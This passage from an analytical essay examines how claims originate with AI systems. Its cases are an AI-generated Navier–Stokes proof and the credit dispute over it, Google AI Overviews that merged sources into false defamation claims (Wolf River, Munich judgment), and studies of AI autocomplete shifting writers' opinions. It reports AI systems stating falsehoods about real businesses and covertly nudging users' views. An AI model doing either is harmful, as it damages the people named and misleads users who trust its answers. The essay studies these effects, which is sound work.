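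GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement accurately states the Clay problem.

The paper's title page lists "OPENAI" as the only author, so it reveals little about who originated what. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that readers cannot tell from this credit who supplied the strategy, what the company's researchers contributed, and what the agents did.

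### How alike the approaches are

Quanta Magazine wrote that both teams had relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman told the magazine that those two were the heroes of the story. Yet OpenAI's paper cites none of their work in its 16 references. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI's proof relates to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

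The mathematics partly explains the disagreement. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which starts from a solution with a well-behaved force. One adds a small, rapidly oscillating correction that makes the flow more singular but barely changes the force, then repeats the step with ever faster oscillations. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a variant of this strategy. In a separate post, Tao (2026) notes that the slower flow amplifies the fast waves, but the waves barely affect the slower flow.

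Like the older strategy, OpenAI's proof uses a large flow to amplify small waves and puts what is left over into a smooth force. But in OpenAI's proof the vortex already blows up without the waves, which act back on it by supplying momentum that the force cannot. In the older strategy, the accumulating waves are the blow-up, and the aim is to keep their effect on the slower flow small.

Both approaches can therefore be described as "blow-up with a smooth force, using waves that a larger flow amplifies", but they differ in how the singularity forms. As with bixonimania, whether they count as the same depends on how detailed the description is. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have priority for the broadly described approach, though it would take further evidence to show that the agents got it from them.

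### The dispute over the Codex sessions

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put drafts of their work into Codex, which raised the possibility that OpenAI's new model had learned from them. The public statements came in this order:

- **7 September.** Just before midnight in New York, Buckmaster released the Euler result and a statement. He had asked OpenAI whether the model had access to the pair's Codex sessions or had trained on them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes his account: the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether it had used their data and was accusing nobody.
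- **8 September.** OpenAI announced its proof. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differed significantly. It considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products (data stripped of identifying details) had helped improve its models. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."
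- **9 September.** OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.
- **20 October.** The journal Science returned to the dispute. As Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises its report, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Neither mathematician claimed to have proof that it had.

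The denial of 9 September is stronger than the statement of 8 September but narrower. It covers only the previous two months, back to early July, which includes the breakthrough of 15 August but excludes most of the year's earlier work. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although by October the company was speaking of both men's. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI checked the recent sessions in between and still could not rule out a trace of older ones. Outsiders have only the company's word for the result of that check.

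Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type by default, but that people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Live Science could not determine which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use of Codex.

### Which counterfactuals matter

Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably not have started on 1 September, since by its own account the rumour helped to prompt the effort. But the company had a much stronger model and an obvious interest in famous problems, and a month later it released that model's answers to hundreds of others. So the rumour affected the date, but perhaps not whether the system would find a proof. It also conveyed no mathematics. The rumour was false but helped to bring about a true claim, as the invented 23 per cent did when it led to the council's correction.

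*Without the Codex sessions*, would the agents still have found their proof? This is the counterfactual at the centre of the dispute, and several kinds of evidence would bear on it:

- The account's data settings, with proof that OpenAI had followed them, could close the training route at once.
- A dated record of the training data for every version of the model used, including the one that OpenAI switched to partway through, would let an independent auditor search for the drafts and for anything derived from them.
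- The agents' 2.7 million messages should show when the vortex and the pulses first appeared and what led up to them. A trail of failed attempts and repairs would suggest that the agents worked the construction out for themselves. A step peculiar to the unpublished drafts, arriving fully formed, would suggest the opposite.

Finding the drafts in the training data would not show that the model used them for this proof. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without them and repeat the run many times, which would be enormously expensive. The difference in mechanism is some evidence against copying. So is the agents' first Euler result, which was unforced, while the drafts were about a forced problem. But neither observation rules out a smaller influence, since just learning that a smooth force can be made to work for Euler could save a researcher months.

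Influence could also have bypassed the model. According to Research POP, Science's report raises the possibility that a company could analyse many conversations together to see which problems are close to a breakthrough without reproducing anyone's text. The report presents this as a general risk and gives no evidence that it happened here. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI turned to the forced problem after hearing of the pair's work. OpenAI says it assigned every version of the problem from the beginning. Time-stamped copies of the first prompts would show whether it did.

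It is hard to guess what would have happened without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The agents could read a stored copy of the web, so they may well have had access to the papers during the run, whether or not the papers were in their training data. Logs of the pages they opened would help show whether they read them. But an agent told to prove alternative C has to consider forces even if it has read no work on them, because the force is part of the alternative.

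*Without OpenAI's system*, somebody else would probably have settled the Clay problem soon. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao thought that proving blow-up for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force looked very feasible in the near future, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge's method had a high likelihood of extending to it. Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge had the result without a force, which would have been enough for the prize problem because a force of zero is also smooth. This is preemption, as with Ana's newspaper, and it means OpenAI's system made less difference to what mathematicians know by the end of 2026.

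### Why the theorem and its approach have different origins

Nobody disputes that staff told the agents to look for a breakdown with a force. They gave the agents alternatives C and D, which Fefferman had written down in 2000. So the general direction did not originate in the system, even if the agents never opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and no Codex session reached the training data. If the agents also learned it from those papers, it has a second human source.

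But the prompts did not contain the answer. Between them, the groups of agents received both the claim that flows stay smooth and the claim that they can break down, and it took a proof to decide which was true. The proof's specific claims, such as that a vortex with these proportions can blow up while two families of pulses keep the force smooth, do not appear in any alternative of the Clay problem. On the available evidence, they originated in the system. Finding them in the pair's drafts during an audit would change that conclusion, but not the one about where the general direction originated.

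The bare sentence "a smooth force can make the Navier–Stokes equations blow up" is harder to attribute. Fefferman had stated it as a possibility, and by 7 September Tao could describe it as widely expected. OpenAI's system gave specialists who already expected it a conclusive reason to believe it, much as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did for people who already believed the hypothesis. A newspaper reader who first heard of it on 8 September may have got the belief from the system's proof, through a journalist, although people had formulated the sentence long before. The theorem originated in the system in the sense that the system proved what had been an open possibility, using claims that nobody is known to have made before.

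## False claims that no person had made

A search engine can originate a false claim by mistake when it combines two accurate web pages into a sentence that neither contains. Several people and companies have sued Google over claims of this kind in AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes, with links to web pages, above Google's ordinary search results.

### Merging sources and filling gaps

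Suppose one page reports that the state has sued company X, and another contains complaints about company Y, which sells the same product. Someone searches for "Y lawsuit", and the search tool retrieves both pages because they share a topic and a place. The model then writes about Y with text about a lawsuit in its context, so "the state has sued Y" is a likely continuation.

In a *merger*, the sources state F(*a*) and G(*b*), and the system outputs F(*b*) because it treats *a* and *b* as the same entity, though no source says they are. Combining sources is not itself a mistake, since F(*b*) would follow if a third source said that *a* and *b* were the same.

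A system can also *fill a gap* by supplying a plausible detail, such as a date or a percentage, that the answer seems to need but the sources leave out. Ana's chatbot did this with its 23 per cent. Sometimes the question creates the gap. For example, a person may type a company's name and "lawsuit" without claiming that there is a lawsuit, and the model may then make that claim by describing one.

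Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports a case in which a model may have merged facts about two people. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that an Overview included the claim that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article did not include it. In the story behind the series, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, Larry Hall, who is serving a life sentence. If Keene's account of the Overview is accurate, the model probably attributed Hall's sentence to him. Nobody has proved the allegations, but a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026.

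### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees found an Overview saying that the firm "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The firm says that the attorney general has never sued it. The court file that opens with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) includes a complaint that goes through the four sources the Overview cited:

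- a Star Tribune article about homeowners who said they had paid large hidden fees for solar panels
- a customer review on the website Angie's List
- a statement by the attorney general from April 2022, announcing a lawsuit against ten other parties in the solar business
- a KROC News article about that lawsuit, which named four sales companies and their lenders

According to the complaint, the attorney general's statement and the KROC article never mention Wolf River. The newspaper article and the review may mention it, since the complaint denies only that they report such a lawsuit or make particular accusations against the firm. So the sources seem to fit the pattern of a false claim that merges a real lawsuit against some companies with separate material about another.

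Other searches produced different versions. In one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022 along with other solar companies. In another, the lawsuit was filed in March 2024 and Wolf River was one of several "solar lending companies", although it makes no loans. A third linked the firm to settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. These differences suggest that the system kept adding the firm's name to reports about other companies. If it had copied one mistaken report, the versions should have agreed on the date and on what kind of company Wolf River was.

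Some customers took the claim seriously. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024, and that former customers said they had backed out after reading about a settlement on Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer who raised the supposed lawsuit on 5 March 2025. The chief executive said the lawsuit did not exist, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract.

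A cancellation is good evidence that the customer gave the claim some credence, but not that the customer was sure of it. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the state is suing an installer may reasonably choose another. The holder-level origin is clearer here than in the case of Ana's newspaper, because there was probably no backup cause. If no page said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, a customer who had read the four sources instead would not have found the claim in them. A claim that a system originates by merging will often have no backup cause, at least until other people repeat it.

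The case has not reached a verdict. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, with an accompanying letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In June it raised its damages estimate to between $110 million and $210 million, and Google moved the case to federal court. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court because the March letter had started a 30-day deadline that Google missed. That ruling, the latest reported step, settles only which court will hear the case. In its formal answer, Google refers to the quoted Overviews and web pages for their contents and denies Wolf River's account wherever it differs from them.

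### The Munich judgment

A German court went further and compared the Overviews with their sources. The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond. In January 2026, someone searched twice for the name of the house's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, and both Overviews began with "Yes". One said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and the other said that there were indications of scams. The Overviews also linked the publisher to companies accused of trapping people in subscriptions, listed the features of the supposed scam, and included advice on what to do.

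The first source for both was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning does not mention the publishers. An affidavit stated that the publishers had no connection with the companies in the Overviews, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts. It seems very likely that the earlier Overviews had confused the two.

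On 28 May 2026 the Munich court (LG München I, 2026) prohibited eight of the ten statements the publishing house had objected to, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts had treated search engines as *indirect* interferers, which must act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated Google as a *direct* interferer, which is responsible for the statements as its own.

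Google argued that, as a search engine operator, it automatically displayed other people's information without adopting it as its own. At the hearing it added that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. It also cited bad reviews of the publishers and noted that the disputed text no longer appeared.

The court replied that the Overviews answered the question in their own words, under headings that none of the linked pages used, rather than listing results. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of those pages, including the connection with the other companies. The court described these claims as new statements based on evaluating and linking the contents of different websites, which is what this report calls merger.

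The judges also considered who else the publishers could have sued. The owners of the linked websites had never made the claims, so if Google were not liable either, the publishers would often have had no remedy. The links did not free Google from liability, because people are normally still liable for a statement that readers could refute by further research. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. An Overview makes sense by itself, and these gave no hint that they might be unreliable. Google could also have checked them against the linked pages without contacting anyone.

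*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Connor, writing for Deutsche Welle, also noted that the ruling was not final, and no decision on an appeal has been reported since. A higher court could decide that Google is only indirectly liable and still leave the comparison between the Overviews and the linked pages intact.

### Section 230

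In the United States, the comparable dispute is about Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish through them. Under the law, a service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a search engine links to a defamatory newspaper article, the search engine is protected because the newspaper provided the information.

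Google listed Section 230 among its defences against Wolf River in April 2025, without setting out an argument. It could argue that other publishers supplied everything in the Overview, including the material on the lawsuit and hidden fees, and that its system only arranged it. Wolf River could answer that it is suing over one sentence about itself, which neither the attorney general nor KROC News supplied, because neither mentioned the firm. Wolf River's argument looks stronger, because a defamation claim concerns a specific statement rather than its general subject.

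The words "even in part" also mean that a service can lose protection for content that others helped to provide. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered Roommates.com, a website that required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. Users chose the answers, but the court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. The court's test was whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. For an Overview, that is close to the question of whether the system added the false part.

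Courts can let such cases proceed without settling who provided the information. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a Delaware case over false statements by its AI tools. Judge Adams wrote that the issues reveal "a new frontier for defamation law", but Google's motion reportedly argued that the activist, Robert Starbuck, had not satisfied certain elements of a defamation claim.

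### Liability and origination

These tests determine whether a company is responsible for a statement. They sometimes require the same evidence as judging where the statement originated, but they can give different results.

Four of the statements that the Munich court prohibited may have come from dissatisfied customers. According to these statements, the publishers demanded payment from people who had already paid, often changed names and web addresses, did not unlock digital content, and could not be reached. Google showed the court reviews and forum posts with similar complaints. The court still held Google responsible, because anonymous reviews did not show that the claims were true and Google had adopted the claims by rewording them. If the system took the complaint about digital content from a review, the claim originated with the reviewer and the system only selected it. The court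 did not have to decide whether this had happened, because Google was liable either way.

The court refused to prohibit the statement that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector. It was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The system may still have made it up. The court also did not prohibit the statement that the publishing house sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which appeared in neither Overview. Readers might have inferred this from what they read. The Overview would then have caused their belief, but they would have drawn the conclusion themselves.

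How courts describe the system also depends on the area of law. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court considered Overviews that compared branded perfumes with cheap imitations. *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026) quotes the court's finding that Google does not steer the content of these texts and only creates the technical conditions for presenting what third parties have written. This sounds like the reverse of the Munich court's view, but each court could be right about the dispute before it. The Berlin case was about whether Google had *used* the perfume trademarks in its own commercial communication, and the websites in that case did make the comparisons.

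| What the search engine does | Does the system originate the claim? | The Munich court's approach | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to a page that makes a false claim | No | Liable only after notice of an obvious violation | Protected |
| Restates the page's claim in new words | No | Liable, as with the customer complaints | Open to argument |
| Merges two pages into a claim that neither makes | Yes | Liable | Weak case for protection |

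A court can also find a statement false without proof that it is false. The Munich court, ruling on an interim injunction, placed the burden of proof on Google for the most damaging factual statements, and it treated some as untrue because Google had not shown them to be true. Someone asking only where a belief came from does not have to settle whether it is true.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

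Nonsense in AI-assisted writing can originate outside the AI. One example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," which has appeared in a number of scientific papers although no such technique exists. Bacteriologists call cells vegetative when they are growing rather than dormant, and *scanning* electron microscopy is a standard method.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice by accident. Software used to digitise two-column papers from the 1950s read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in English text by Iranian scientists. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a slip in typing or translation would produce it.

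Language models came third. In 2025 the researchers Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri gave several models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly supplied the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers thought the phrase had most likely entered the training text through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that may also have spread bixonimania.

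The phrase did not originate in a language model, although nobody ever meant it and the scanning software that produced it was also a machine. The words were already in digital text before GPT-3, which learned to repeat them and so spread them.

If a chatbot drafts a methods section that says "we examined the leaves by vegetative electron microscopy", the claim about those leaves is new, even though the phrase is not. A reader's belief that the team used this technique on the leaves would originate with the chatbot, while the belief that the technique exists would trace back to the scanned pages or the Persian slip. The phrase does not prove that a chatbot wrote the paper, since a Persian-speaking author can still make the original mistake.

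### A test for origination

The cases suggest a test with three steps, which an investigator can apply after fixing the exact wording of the claim.

1. **Find the earliest statement.** Look for the claim itself, in any words, and not just for texts on the same subject.
2. **Check whether it reached the system.** It could have done so through the training text, a retrieved page or something the user typed. An intermediary counts, so a copy of a copy is enough.
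3. **Ask whether the system added the false content.** Set the output beside what the system received and find the part that makes it false. If that part was already in the input, the system passed it on. If it appears only in the output, the system originated it.

The third step matters because most false answers contain a lot of accurate material. Almost everything in the Wolf River Overviews about hidden fees and sales tactics may have been true of someone else. The Overviews were false because they applied those claims to Wolf River, so the investigator has to trace the connection between the company's name and the lawsuit.

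| Claim | Earliest known statement | Did the system add the false content? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney general is suing Wolf River | The Overviews | Yes, by putting the firm into a lawsuit against others | Originated, if the complaint describes the sources correctly |
| The Munich publishers are connected with the subscription companies | The Overviews | Yes, by joining pages about different companies | Originated, on the court's findings |
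| The publishers often change names | Possibly forum posts | Only if the posts did not reach it | Open |
| Vegetative electron microscopy is a technique | Scanned papers from the 1950s | No | Passed on |

Under this test, a claim originates in the system if it first occurs there, not counting earlier statements that never reached the system. A claim can therefore originate in an accidental mix-up.

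### When the training text is secret

The Munich court compared the Overviews with the pages they linked to, which showed that the false connection did not come from those pages. But the model had also learned from an enormous amount of text that the court never saw. For example, a forum user might once have written, wrongly, that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. If that post was in the training text and the user later deleted it, a search of the web today would miss it, and the system would seem to have originated a claim that it had only repeated.

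How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that an earlier statement exists and reached the system, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find it if so. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that there is one is

*q*(1 − *s*) / [1 − *qs*]

Suppose *q* is 20 per cent. If the developer allows a search of the full training text and the retrieved pages, *s* might be 0.9, and the probability falls to about 2 per cent. If outsiders can search only what remains on the public web, *s* might be 0.3, and it falls only to about 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a search that finds nothing can justify a firm verdict in one case and only a tentative one in another.

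Other evidence can partly make up for the missing text. For example, the versions of the Wolf River lawsuit conflict, and a single false post would probably have produced more consistent answers. An experiment would provide stronger evidence. An investigator could invent several solar companies and search for each name with "lawsuit" and "Minnesota". If the Overviews repeatedly included the claim that the attorney general was suing these companies, the system would be producing it by merging, because nobody can have written about companies that do not exist. This would show that the system can make the mistake, which makes it more likely that it did so with Wolf River. However, the experiment would have to use the same version of the system, and Google changes its Overviews often.

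The date of the system also matters because the court file, which quotes the false Overviews at length, is now public. A later model trained on that file could pick up the false claim that the attorney general sued Wolf River from the company's own complaint and repeat it. The claim would still have originated in the system that wrote the Overviews in 2024.

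## Separating a new framing from a new claim

In Ana's second conversation, the chatbot calls the congestion charge "a tax on commuters" and she turns against it, although the answer contains no facts that are new to her. The test for origination can't be applied here because it requires content that appears in the output but not in what the system received. An investigator first needs a way to separate what an answer asserts from how it is worded.

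### Two kinds of framing

*Equivalence framing* means describing the same facts in different words. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example. People were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

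Programmes A and C describe the same outcome in different words, as do B and D. Under each programme, an average of 200 of the 600 people survive. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain option, A, while only 22 per cent of the second group chose its equivalent, C.

A change of unit can have the same function. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of reporting the number of families who lost their homes as 100 a day or as a yearly total. Her manuscript puts that total at 3,650, but 100 times 365 is 36,500. The error turns the second version from a rewording of the first into a different claim, which is false if the daily figure is right.

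Even a correct rewording can give the reader extra information. Brugman cites Sher and McKenzie's argument that people who report two-thirds support for a policy, rather than one-third opposition, hint that they favour it. A reader may take the same hint from a chatbot, though its choice of words may reflect only what is common in its training text.

*Emphasis framing* draws attention to some considerations and away from others. A politician can talk about homelessness as a wrong done to children or as a cost to the emergency services. According to a review that Brugman wrote with Christian Burgers, about nine in ten of the frames that researchers had tested in experiments on political framing were emphasis frames. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), describe the effect with a simple model of an attitude:

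attitude = Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is in respect *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that respect, with the weights adding up to 1. Say Ana rates the charge +4 for air quality and −3 for fairness to commuters, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Her attitude is 2.8 − 0.9 = +1.9. If the phrase "a tax on commuters" changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, her attitude becomes 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. She now opposes the charge, though her ratings for air quality and fairness haven't changed. The invented 23 per cent would instead add a consideration (the shops) or make her rating of it worse.

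A change in the weights only partly explains how issue frames affect opinion. Slothuus found in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* that frames work through different psychological processes in different people. Druckman (2001) points out that researchers use the word "frame" both for a speaker's words and for the way a person understands an issue. The chat log contains only the words, and Ana could read "a tax on commuters" and keep thinking about air quality.

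### The removal test

To find out whether an answer did more than frame, an investigator can take these steps:

1. List everything the answer asserts, including what it takes for granted.
2. Rewrite each item in the plainest words available, and ignore the order and the space that the answer gave it.
3. Cross out every item that the person already accepted.

If nothing is left, the answer only reframed what the person already had. Otherwise, the answer added content, and the investigator can then ask whether the system took that content from an earlier statement or originated it.

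The list for "a tax on commuters" has two items: drivers who enter at busy hours must pay the council, and many of them are on their way to work. Ana already accepted both. The word "tax" could add a third, since people often assume that a tax goes into a general budget, but Ana knows that the council would spend the money on buses, so no new claim is left on the list. But the chatbot's figure of 23 per cent stays on the list no matter how plainly one states it.

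In the second conversation, the chatbot never says that the charge would do more harm than good. Ana draws that conclusion herself, so the chain of transmission behind her belief begins with her, even if she would not have drawn it without the answer. If the chatbot had ended its answer with that conclusion, the statement would have stayed on the list, and she would have got the claim from the chatbot. The frame may also have come from people. Opponents of congestion charges have had good reason to call them taxes, and if the model picked up the phrase from them, it selected an existing frame.

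The third step is the hardest, because people believe many things they are not thinking about. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about the effects of social media with an AI assistant. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about benefits but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong!" Both presumably already knew that misinformation and harassment exist online. If a person would have agreed with a statement beforehand without evidence, it seems best to cross it out and count the suggestion as emphasis. If the person would have answered "I don't know", the statement stays.

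### A metaphor that carries a causal claim

Suppose the chatbot had written that the charge would be "a tourniquet on the high street". A tourniquet stops blood flow, and tissue without blood dies. The sentence could mean only that fewer cars will reach the centre, which Ana knows because that is the purpose of the charge. It could also mean that the shops depend on customers who drive, and that the charge will keep enough of them away to close the shops. That is a causal claim about where the shops' income comes from, and she may never have considered it.

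Both readings are reasonable, so the answer depends on which one Ana took from the metaphor. We could test this by telling her that nearly all the shops' customers arrive on foot or by bus. If her opposition weakens, she had accepted the causal claim, and the metaphor gave her more than a framing. If she is unmoved and says the charge is still hard on commuters, she had not relied on that claim.

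Even if it does weaken her opposition, the causal claim may not have originated in the system. The retailers' association had forecast an empty high street, and the chatbot may only have turned that forecast into an image. Brugman mentions a similarly ambiguous metaphor, policymaking as poker. It can be a lively way to say that politicians compete, or it can lead a reader to believe that they are bluffing.

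### Experiments with AI writing assistants

Autocomplete seems useful for studying framing because it offers people wording for their own opinions. The experiments clearly show that it can change those opinions. The cause is less certain, because the suggestions usually contain arguments and the participants also write.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Across the whole answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard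 deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Nobody in the experiment read the same arguments without the writing tool, so the shift could have come from new content, from emphasis or from the writing itself.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others added such a group in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of testing from GPT-3.5, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the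 AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

So the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. But a suggestion, unlike an item on a list, appears when the writer has paused, continues the writer's own sentence, and is offered for the writer to use. The extra effect could therefore come from emphasis or from the act of writing, and this design does not separate the two.

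The suggestions also contained arguments. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes one from the second experiment. A participant had typed "In my view", and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. A lawyer who opposes the death penalty would cross out the whole sentence, while someone who had never connected the death penalty with the Eighth Amendment would be left with a new claim about the US Constitution. To apply the removal test, the researchers would have had to ask each participant beforehand which arguments they already knew and accepted.

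The 1,097 people in the second experiment gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received GPT-4's suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote alone did not. Having those earlier opinions makes it much harder to attribute the result to differences that existed before the experiment, but it does not separate the effect of framing from the effect of content. Warning people about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those who received AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

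Dolan also reports a shift among the roughly 30 per cent of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. If that is right, suggestions can influence people who decline to use them. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan only that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which may describe an average over everybody. Participants also chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who declined are not a random group, and comparing them with people who wrote alone is less reliable than the main comparison.

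Williams-Ceci says the experiments could not identify the mechanism and mentions three candidates. People may adjust their attitude to fit what they have written, they may infer their attitude from it, or the AI's points may come to mind more easily. The last is close to emphasis framing. The other two depend on what the person wrote, and would presumably work the same way if a teacher had set the essay.

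Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered the topic were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer covered it in words they typed themselves were 65 per cent higher. Part of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the model continued whatever the writer had started. Someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. The random assignment of assistants provides better evidence that the assistants influenced the writers. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. This shows that the assistants affected which topics people raised, but raising a topic is different from making a claim about it, and the analysis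 cannot show whether anyone learned anything.

In the interviews, writers often edited a suggestion while keeping its framing. One deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, making their own claim about a subject the assistant had chosen.

UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes a design that comes closer to isolating framing. Participants read the résumés of two closely matched candidates, "Jennifer" and "John", then evaluated them from memory while an AI assistant suggested short phrases. The résumés stayed the same while the researchers varied the phrases for Jennifer, such as "analytical and logical approach". But a phrase can still add a new claim, because a writer who no longer has the résumé may come to believe that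 it showed an analytical approach when it did not.

Fully separating a new framing from a new claim would require an experiment that gives people only statements they accepted in an earlier survey. One group would read these statements as a plain list, and another would read them in loaded wording. A third would receive the loaded wording as suggestions while writing, and a fourth would watch a recording of someone else's writing session. Since nobody would have new content to learn, the difference between the two reading groups would measure the effect of wording. The difference between the writing and watching groups would measure how much people change their own opinions by writing.

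### What rewording tells readers about the writer

An AI assistant can change what readers think a writer's opinion is, even if the opinion itself stays the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23 per cent of the time. Separate readers judged the same people 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI-assisted versions. The study did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed.

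The differences were largest, averaging 10.5 points across 20 scales, when the model had only a rating and had to supply the reasons itself. They averaged 4.8 points when it rewrote a finished paragraph. So some of the effect probably comes from added content, but much of it remains when the content is mostly the writer's own.

Suppose Ana is 60 per cent sure that a charge will hurt shops. She asks a chatbot to tidy her letter to the council, and it replaces "I suspect that the charge will hurt shops" with "there is no doubt that the charge will hurt shops". A councillor who reads the letter comes to believe that Ana is certain. The claim that she is certain arose in the chatbot's rewording, even though she signed the letter. Expressions of confidence are therefore part of what a text asserts, and an investigator who dismisses them as emphasis will miss a new claim.

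*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives examples of models changing an essay's claims when asked to correct only its grammar. It also reports an effect opposite to the one Röttger and colleagues found. The share of essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness was 68.9 per cent higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who wrote without one. The difference may arise because Röttger's models were given each writer's position and argued for it, whereas a model given only a question may present both sides.

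### New concepts

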